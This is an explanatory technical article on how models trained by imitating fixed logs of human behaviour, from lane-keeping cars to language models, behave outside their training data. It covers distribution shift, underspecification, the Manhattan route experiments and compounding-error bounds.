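# How models trained only on logged human data behave outside that data

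## Logged human data and the kinds of distribution shift

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from records of how someone else acted. The records may be video of a road together with the driver's steering, the movements of a person guiding a robot arm, or text that people wrote. If they are complete before training starts, and nothing the system does can add to them, they form a fixed log. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. If a system only labels photographs, any mismatch comes from outside causes, but a system that acts can also create one itself, because each action affects what it sees next.

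Lane keeping is a simple example of most of this. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a car at NVIDIA that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. The team filmed the road with cameras behind the windshield and read the driver's steering angle from the car's internal network, collecting about 72 hours of driving by late March 2016. A neural network with about 250,000 parameters learned to turn one camera image into one steering command. The system steered about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

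### States, actions and the training distribution

A *state* is the situation in which the system chooses an *action*. For the lane-keeping car, the state is the camera image, often with the last second or two of video because a still image doesn't show speed. The action is a steering command. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given state. Here the policy is the trained network. One drive produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in the task. A one-minute task with ten steering decisions per second has a horizon of 600.

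A *reward* is a number that scores a step. For lane keeping, it could be minus the distance from the lane centre, so a centred car scores zero and an off-centre one scores less. The sum of rewards over a trajectory is its *return*. In pure imitation the learner receives no reward, but researchers still use one to judge the result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measure an imitator by how far its expected return falls short of the expert's.

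The word *expert* means only the person or system that produced the log. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents imitation as assuming that the expert acts optimally, but Foster and colleagues do not make this assumption. Their view fits logs of ordinary drivers better. A network that copies a driver who cuts corners will also cut corners, which is correct behavior by the standard of imitation.

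The *training distribution* is how often each state and action occurs in the process that produced the data. That process includes the engineers' choices about the data as well as the drivers' behavior. Bojarski and colleagues kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in lane, sampled them at ten frames a second, and raised the share of curves because the raw recordings were mostly straight road. Lane changes were therefore *off-distribution* for the network, meaning absent from its training distribution or very rare in it, even though the drivers had made many. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the states the system will meet and the actions it will need.

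### Three ways to train on a log

*Behaviour cloning* treats the log as a set of questions with answers. The state is the question, and the action the expert took is the answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and the expectation is an average over its entries. The formula comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network that makes the recorded actions most probable. Their joint probability is the product of the probabilities for all entries. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximising into minimising. If the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that entry adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add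 the most. For continuous actions such as steering, engineers often use squared error instead, as the NVIDIA team did. This is the same loss, up to constants, if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output. In both versions, every state in the average comes from the expert's driving, and no term depends on where the network's own action would take the car.

*Offline reinforcement learning* needs a log that also contains rewards, with each entry giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The aim is a policy with a high expected return. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly acts, collects new experience and updates its policy. Offline training uses a dataset collected once, and the policy acts in the real environment only after training.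 Suppose one driver in the log kept to the centre of the lane and another wandered. Behaviour cloning learns a blend of the two, weighted by how much each drove. An offline reinforcement learning method tries to learn which steering led to better returns and to prefer it, usually by estimating the future reward that follows each action. Those estimates can be badly wrong for actions that no driver took.

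A *return-conditioned model* also uses rewards, but it keeps the supervised format of cloning. The method, as set out in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), attaches to each step of the log the reward still to come in that trajectory:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $T$ is the last step. The model learns to predict the action from the recent states and actions and the discounted sum of future rewards. When the model is used, the future rewards are unknown, so the operator enters a target for that sum, typically a high one. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that it avoids value estimates but is still limited by the behaviour in its data.

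### Text as a log of behaviour

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes both main supervised stages of training as imitation. In pretraining, the log is a large body of text and the "expert" is everyone who wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning, the log is a smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$.

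The equivalence is exact. Fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the demonstrations. Since the model produces a response one token at a time, the probability of the whole response is a product over tokens, and the loss breaks into

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. Each term is the behaviour-cloning loss for one state and one action. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) has the fine-tuning loss in just this state-action notation, and in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) the name for it is simply behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. The pretraining objective given in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the same form, divided by the length of the text.

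For agents that operate software, the state also includes observations. Each training example for the screen-operating agent in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) is one step of a task. The model receives the instruction, its recent responses and the current screen, and learns to reproduce a target response containing written reasoning and the action. The loss covers only the response tokens, so this stage trains the model to respond to a given screen but not to predict the next one.

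Some of these logs are only loosely "human data." *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, reports that collecting expert trajectories by hand is slow and costly, and that developers often take them from stronger models instead. The mathematics of cloning is the same when the expert is a model.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort distribution shift by which part of the data changes. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct output.

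Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the distribution of correct outputs for each input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An example is a driving model that was trained on logs from dry summer roads and is then used in snow. A careful driver would respond to any given snowy image much as they would have when the logs were recorded, but the logs contain no snowy images.

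*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, $P(y)$, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same. It arises most naturally when the answer causes the input. Suppose a network in the car uses the picture to predict whether the vehicle ahead is braking. A braking car looks the same in city traffic as on an empty motorway, but braking is far more common in the city, so a network tuned to the motorway will predict it too rarely there.

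Under *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose a car trained on American driving logs is used on an unmarked country lane in Britain. The camera image could have come from Vermont, but the car should now keep left. Under covariate shift the log was only incomplete, but here it is wrong, so imitating it more accurately does not improve the driving.

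Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. A move from New Jersey to London would bring new streets, a different mix of manoeuvres and driving on the other side of the road.

### Shift from the world and shift that the agent causes

The sorting above leaves open where a shift comes from. For that it helps to write down what determines a drive. In the notation of Levine and colleagues, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is

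$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $H$ is the horizon, and $T$ now stands for the environment's response, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. New roads change $d_0$. Ice changes $T$, and if the ice is invisible it also changes the right steering for a picture that looks ordinary, which makes it a concept shift as well. These are shifts from the world, and they would trouble a human driver too.

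Distribution shift occurs even when the world stays the same. If the trained car drives the road where the data was recorded, in the same light and traffic, $d_0$ and $T$ are unchanged. One factor in the product still changes, because the network's policy has replaced the driver's. The two distributions of trajectories would be identical if the policies agreed exactly in every state the driver visits, but a network fitted to a finite log never matches the driver exactly.

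Suppose the network holds a heading 0.2 degrees too far to the right at 25 metres per second. After one second the car is about 9 centimetres off its line. Human drivers wander too, so the log contains images from similar positions and the corrections that followed, and the network may well recover. If it does not, the car is a metre off its line within twelve seconds. The NVIDIA team's simulator counted a human intervention at that distance. Few attentive drivers had drifted that far, so the log has few examples of how to get back. Gao and colleagues call this *policy-induced distribution shift*. In statistical terms it is a covariate shift, because only the frequency of the states has changed, and a good driver would still do the same thing in each.

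Bojarski and colleagues wrote that "training with data from only the human driver is not sufficient" because the car would slowly drift off the road. They therefore added artificial off-centre views to the 72 hours of recordings.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues measured the effect at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. They trained one lane-keeping policy only on logged driving, and two others on states they reached themselves in simulators built from real recordings. Then they started each policy slightly out of position in a separate simulator and checked whether it settled into the lane.

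| Training of the policy | Lane-centre tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on held-out human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Own driving, reprojected video | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own driving, learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched the human log best drove worst by a wide margin. The test simulator's graphics differ from real video, which is a shift that comes from the world, and the second and third policies may have coped better because they had practised on artificial images. But graphics probably don't explain the whole gap, because the tests measured recovery from small offsets, which a log of good driving mostly leaves out.

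During training, a language model predicts each token from words the author wrote, but in use it predicts from words it produced itself. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that a model's own samples can carry it away from the training distribution. When the model only writes, the environment's only response is to add the chosen token to the text. An unfamiliar prompt is therefore a shift from the world, and any further shift that builds up after the prompt comes from the model.

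Departing from the log is part of the purpose of the two methods that use rewards. A cloned policy leaves the expert's states by mistake, whereas an offline reinforcement-learning policy leaves them because it is trained to outperform the expert. The offline policy may then reach states about which, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the dataset contains no information.

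The remedy for a shift depends on its source. Recording more roads helps a driving network handle new roads. More hours of careful driving on roads already recorded will reduce the network's errors but add few images from the edge of the lane.

### Which systems of 2026 learn only from human logs

According to *DriveZero* (2026), most existing end-to-end driving systems, which go straight from camera images to vehicle motion, learn by imitating recorded human driving, and the quality and coverage of the logs limit them. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as large-scale imitation followed by fine-tuning, which may be more imitation or reinforcement learning. So some current driving policies are trained only on human logs, and others are also trained with reinforcement learning.

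Two reports from November 2026 belong to the second group. The model in *AXE* (2026) first learns to imitate recorded trajectories, then practises in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, where colliding or leaving the road brings a penalty and ends the episode. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a driving policy trained further with reinforcement learning in a simulated world had fewer collisions than a strong end-to-end baseline. Both results come from simulation. *OPTED* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, nobody had shown practical reinforcement learning of this kind at the scale that superhuman driving would need.

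Other systems do not fit this division. The openpilot policies of 2025 imitate human driving and use no reward, but they learn from their own simulated driving as well as from a fixed log. Xiong and colleagues used no human demonstrations. Their policy learned by driving against copies of itself for more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres.

Most language models that work as assistants or agents have now been trained with rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes a typical process in which demonstrations guide supervised fine-tuning, and human preferences and automatic checkers then supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's screen-operating agent was trained in that order, and the *Deep Research* survey calls fine-tuning on demonstrations a common warm-up before reinforcement learning. The only language models trained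 purely on logged human data are those whose developers stopped after pretraining or after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Results about cloning therefore apply to a finished system in some cases and to one stage of its training in others. When reward training follows cloning, cloning still affects the later model. Reward training starts from the cloned policy, so the model first tries what the log made likely. Many methods also keep the model near that starting point. For example, Wiliński and colleagues reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the model's responses move away from those of a fixed reference model.

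## Why fitting the data leaves behaviour outside it undetermined

Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over the log. States missing from the log do not contribute to this average, and rare states contribute little. A network can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss and still do almost anything in those states. Its behaviour there depends on its architecture and on details of training that the data do not determine.

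### How little a rare state counts

The cloning loss is easier to examine with its terms grouped by state. Write $d(s)$ for the share of the training distribution that falls on state $s$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. Then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell_\theta(s), \qquad \ell_\theta(s) = -\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\ell_\theta(s)$ is the average loss within one state. It is lowest when the network gives every action the same probability as the expert did. The excess above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the expert's. Each state's loss is weighted by $d(s)$, so a state where $d(s)$ is zero adds nothing to the total loss, and two networks that differ only in such states have exactly the same loss.

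Now take a region that holds 0.001% of the data, in which the expert always takes the same one of two possible actions. A network that copies the expert perfectly has zero loss in the region. A network that flips a coin has a loss of $\ln 2$ there, about 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one). Its average loss over all the data rises by

$$0.00001 \times 0.693 \approx 0.000007 \text{ nats}$$

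The network could make up for this by raising the probability of the recorded action from 0.9 to 0.900006 everywhere else. If all 72 hours of NVIDIA's driving recordings had gone into training at ten frames a second, the region would amount to 26 frames, less than three seconds of driving. Testing on held-out data would probably miss the problem too, because a random sample of 10,000 held-out frames would contain nothing from the region about nine times in ten.

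By the same arithmetic, if a network's average excess loss is $\varepsilon$, its average excess within a region of weight $w$ can be as high as $\varepsilon / w$. An average excess of 0.001 nats would be an excellent fit, but within a region of weight 0.00001 the average excess could still be 100 nats, enough for the network to give the expert's action almost no probability.

A low loss does not rule out bad behaviour in rare states, but real networks often behave sensibly in them. A large network can fit all 26 frames if it trains for long enough, and it uses the same weights in rare states as in common ones. A network that finds lane markings on a thousand ordinary roads may well find them on a road unlike any in the log. But the loss does not measure performance on that road, so another network with the same loss may fail there.

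### Equal fit, different behaviour elsewhere

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*, as in the 2020 paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It is easiest to see with a single curve.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks to reproduce $x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3. The networks had 64 hidden units each and differed in the function that each unit applies to its input. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range. Outside it they separated:

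- ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the whole network is a chain of straight pieces. Beyond the data it continues its last piece. If that piece has a slope of 6, the network predicts about 27 at $x = 6$, where the right answer is 36.
- Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so the network did too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, gave a network that kept growing on both sides, but in a straight line. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100, and the right answer is 40,000.

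The choice of unit settled most of this, but not all of it. When Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of various widths from different random starts, 14 grew on both sides and one flattened out on the left. (The odd one out also fitted the data worse than the others of its width, so this is not a pure case of equal fit.)

Data can determine a model's behaviour far outside their range if the architecture happens to suit the problem. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$, a V made of two straight lines, continues it with almost no error at any distance, provided the point of the V lies within the data, because the network extends the correct straight lines. Rocha and colleagues contrast this with a saw-tooth of fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent all fifty, but if the data cover only three, they don't determine the other forty-seven. What a log determines therefore depends on the kind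 of network that learns from it. For driving or conversation, nobody knows in advance that the network's natural way of extending a pattern is the right one.

Networks with the same architecture can also differ because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes this as a familiar problem in medical imaging, where models with similar validation accuracy can behave quite differently on data outside the training distribution.

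Seeds also matter for language models, at least for small ones after pretraining alone. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models trained from five seeds at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions of same-size models at 4,662 points in held-out text. By the end of training, the predictions were close where the next token was common, but where it was rare they were further apart than at the start, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. For part of training, the models' predictions diverged even as each model fit the text better.

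Rare tokens still appear in the data, so this is evidence about thin coverage, not absent coverage. Other findings also limit how much it shows. Larger models reconverged faster late in training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that one of the five runs at the largest size, the 410-million-parameter run with seed 3, had spikes in its loss and is an outlier. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of these models, reports highly consistent training dynamics across its fifty runs.

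### Confident errors and constant guesses

For inputs far from the data, two studies of image classifiers reached conclusions that look opposed.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers become certain of themselves at a distance. Such a classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes each score with one linear formula per region. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class $k$ is

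$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. Each score is a straight line in $\alpha$, and the steepest line pulls ahead of the rest without limit. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The proof needs only that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in that region, and it then holds for almost every starting input. Nothing in it depends on whether the winning class is right.

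The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on actual images. They trained one network to sort CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into ten classes such as cars and birds. They then tested it on images that belonged to none of these classes and compared it with a second network, which was also trained to give all ten classes equal confidence on noise images.

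| Images shown | Mean confidence, standard training | Mean confidence, noise images added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Test error doesn't distinguish the two networks, which both misclassified 8.87% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, even though the first is confident about house numbers and the second mostly isn't. The second network's low confidence on noise is expected because it trained on that kind of noise, but it had never trained on house numbers. Its confidence on unfamiliar photographs was the same as the first network's.

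Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of their networks drifted towards a single value, close to the best constant guess:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

If a network could not see its input, it would minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ by giving the same answer every time. A classifier would output the frequency of each class in the training data, and a network trained with squared error would output the average of the training answers.

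They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, with shifts such as blur, added noise, and sketches in place of photographs. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant guess. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

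Kang and colleagues also looked inside the networks for a cause. Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to the narrow set of patterns that the training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs fit these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. The accumulated constants were close to the best constant guess.

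The pattern has exceptions. When the experimenters altered images to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces followed the pattern under blur but not under speckled noise, where it predicted higher and higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. The text experiment also has a weakness. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the shifted product reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident where they are wrong, so this may have exaggerated the drift.

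The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments of Hein's team, confidence fell from 0.95 on familiar photographs to about 0.8 on other images, which is the direction Kang's team describes. But it stayed well above 0.10, the constant guess for ten equally common classes. "Far" also has a different meaning in each study. In the theorem, an input grows larger and larger while its pattern stays the same. Blurring a photograph or swapping it for a sketch changes the pattern but leaves pixel values in their usual range. The mathematical analysis by Kang's team assumes inputs of limited size, so it does not cover the case in the theorem.

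Rocha and colleagues offer a different reconciliation. They point out that softmax outputs are bounded and that many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within bounds. Small networks that predict an unbounded number have neither. This explains why the predictions of their own curve-fitting networks diverged, but not why classifiers can be confident, since classifier outputs also pass through a softmax. Normalisation also seems inessential, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking signals in networks without it. Rocha's team did not rerun the 2023 experiments. They tested ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is supposed to warn of unfamiliar inputs. On a wave pattern whose spacing changes with distance from the centre, the ensembles were confidently wrong about distant points, so agreement between networks is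 weak evidence that the data determined the answer.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how the training objective affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In their task, naming the right CIFAR-10 class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained one network to predict the score of each choice. Naming any given class scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so the best constant guess favours abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions drifted toward that guess and it abstained more often. A standard classifier did about equally well on familiar images but almost never abstained, because its constant guess is only a list of class frequencies. The first network became more cautious because the experimenters had chosen a task and a loss that made abstaining the best constant answer.

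All these networks came from supervised training, and none had to act over many steps. By the same reasoning, on unfamiliar inputs a steering network trained with squared error would drift towards the average steering angle in its log, which is roughly straight ahead and wrong for a bend, and a pretrained language model towards the overall frequency of each token. These are extrapolations from the classifier results, and Kang and colleagues list imitation learning among the cases that still need study.

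### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models learned to predict the next direction. This is behaviour cloning on sequences of actions, without any reward training.

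A program generated all the routes, and none came from drivers' records. For the first training set, it computed the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, it used the same kind of endpoints but added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, which produced several routes for a ride. For the third, it generated random walks that started at random intersections and took random turns, so the endpoints didn't come from taxi rides either.

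All three models were excellent by the usual measures. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. For pairs of points they had not seen together, they produced complete routes that were legal 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one, and the model had to continue from there. A random detour was any legal turn, and an adversarial detour was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Every detour left a legal route to the destination within the length limit. The table gives the fraction of rides that stayed legal.

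| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
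| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

In the 1% column, about a third of the adversarial rides failed. A typical shortest-path sequence is about 41 tokens long, so at a detour rate of 1% only about a third of rides would include a detour. By this rough estimate, one wrong turn was usually enough to make a ride fail. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so the training data held no example of what to do after one.

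Random walks contain every kind of turn, and the model trained on them performed far better than the others. It also had more training data than the others and was much larger than the shortest-path model. Size alone can't explain its advantage, because the model trained on paths with delays was equally large and did no better than the shortest-path model. It is harder to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

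Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast with logs of real human play. They tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games, in which strong players reach few of the positions the rules allow. Without detours, both models made legal moves. When 10% of moves were random detours, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

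Testing single moves can miss all this for the same reason the average loss does. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when its column is already full.

They therefore devised stricter tests. In one, they took two different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same final destination, and checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed in half of the cases, and the other two passed in 10% or fewer. When they drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and links that would have to pass above other streets. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering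 the true street map."

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal signals and found a good map after all. Each intersection had its own pattern of activity. On rides not used in training, they could read off the current intersection at one layer with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict where each street led for 89.2% of the turns they tested.

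The model might not use the readable pattern to make its choices, so the researchers tested this by editing the pattern. While the model was at one intersection, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the turn that would have been right from the false position in 93% of 200 trials. It chose that turn in 8% of trials when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit.

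The failures came from how the model stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the true position is normally much stronger than the others. When it weakens, noise can make another intersection's signal the strongest, and the model then favours turns that are legal at that intersection. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

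The signal weakened most when the model had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of those in held-out rides from the training distribution. Random-walk rides tend to wander near their destinations, and their start and goal are typically 9 moves apart. The typical distance was 32 moves in the stress test, which uses the same kind of rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. In that test, these states made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

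These are the rare states described in the average-loss argument. If the model had given half of its probability to illegal turns throughout that 0.1%, its average training loss would have risen by only 0.0007 nats. In the stress test the same states were 54 times as common, and mistakes in them mattered much more because a single illegal move invalidates a ride. The detours had a similar effect, since repeated wrong turns kept the model far from its goal late in the ride.

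To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under 75% adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The 63.1% is somewhat higher than the 0.51 in the table of detours.) The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the first test but only a quarter in the second, so a weak position signal does not fully explain the failures. Only an experimenter could make this repair, because it required the true position from outside the model.

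The random-walk model encoded most of the information it needed but failed to use it in unfamiliar states. The two shortest-path models seem to have a more basic problem, which is that they never learned most of the map. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections from them. However, Vafa and colleagues had earlier used a different method, a separately trained linear readout, on the same kinds of model and recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path models may therefore hold more information than Beckmann and colleagues found.

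Both problems appear as illegal turns, but they call for different remedies. A model that lacks the map needs data about the missing streets, while one that has the map but loses track of its position needs training in the states where that happens. For the latter, Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding rides that are both long and far from their goal. Models with equally good maps can still differ in reliability. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a smaller model trained on random walks, whose intersections were just as readable, at 99.7%. It succeeded on 77.5% of the detour rides, against 63.1% for the larger model.

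## How small errors carry an agent away from its data

In the Manhattan experiments, the researchers pushed the models off their usual routes by replacing some of their turns. A policy that acts alone can stray from the situations in its data through its own mistakes, and each mistake can make the next more likely, which is called *compounding error*. The harm depends on how long the task is and whether the agent can return to familiar situations.

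### Why cost can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the standard result that a policy trained only by cloning can fall short of its demonstrator by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the clone would choose a different action from the expert's in the state the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps. A test on held-out human data measures this average error rate.

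Now start the clone and the expert from the same place. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the log may offer no guidance, so in the worst case the clone pays 1 more than the expert at that step and at every later one, which makes $H - t + 1$ steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy, then

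$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H - t + 1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ counts the opportunities to make a mistake. The other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$ at each step and never recovers is off course at step $t$ with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t$. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of steps off course. The table compares this policy with one that errs at the same rate but gets back on course within five steps.

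| Steps in the task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery within five steps | The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | at most 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 48 | at most 0.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | at most 5 | 10,000 |

If a policy can't recover from its errors, making the task ten times longer, from 100 to 1,000 steps, increases its time off course almost a hundredfold. The growth slows on even longer tasks, because the policy can't be off course for longer than the task lasts. When the policy can recover, its time off course grows only in proportion to the task's length.

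A cleverer proof could not remove the square in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a sequence predictor with error rate $\varepsilon$ makes an expected

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12$$

mistakes when it runs on its own outputs. The formula is that of a system in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake happens to put it right. With one error in 10,000 steps it gives about 47 mistakes in 1,000, nearly as many as with no recovery at all. Accidental repairs are too rare to help.

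### Recoverability

A task is *recoverable* if a single wrong action does limited harm once a competent agent takes over. Ross and colleagues measure this harm with $u$, the largest amount by which one wrong action can raise the total remaining cost if the expert controls every later step. If a car drifts towards the edge of a wide lane, a good driver corrects it in a second or two, so $u$ is small however long the trip. If the car drives off a bridge, even a good driver can't correct the mistake, so $u$ includes the cost of every remaining step.

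They prove that

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_E) + u H \varepsilon'$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is again a rate of disagreement with the expert. The proof hands control over one step at a time. Compare a run in which the learner acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the learner acts for $k+1$ steps. The two differ in one action, so the second costs at most $u$ more, and only when the learner and the expert disagree. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner takes $H$ such swaps.

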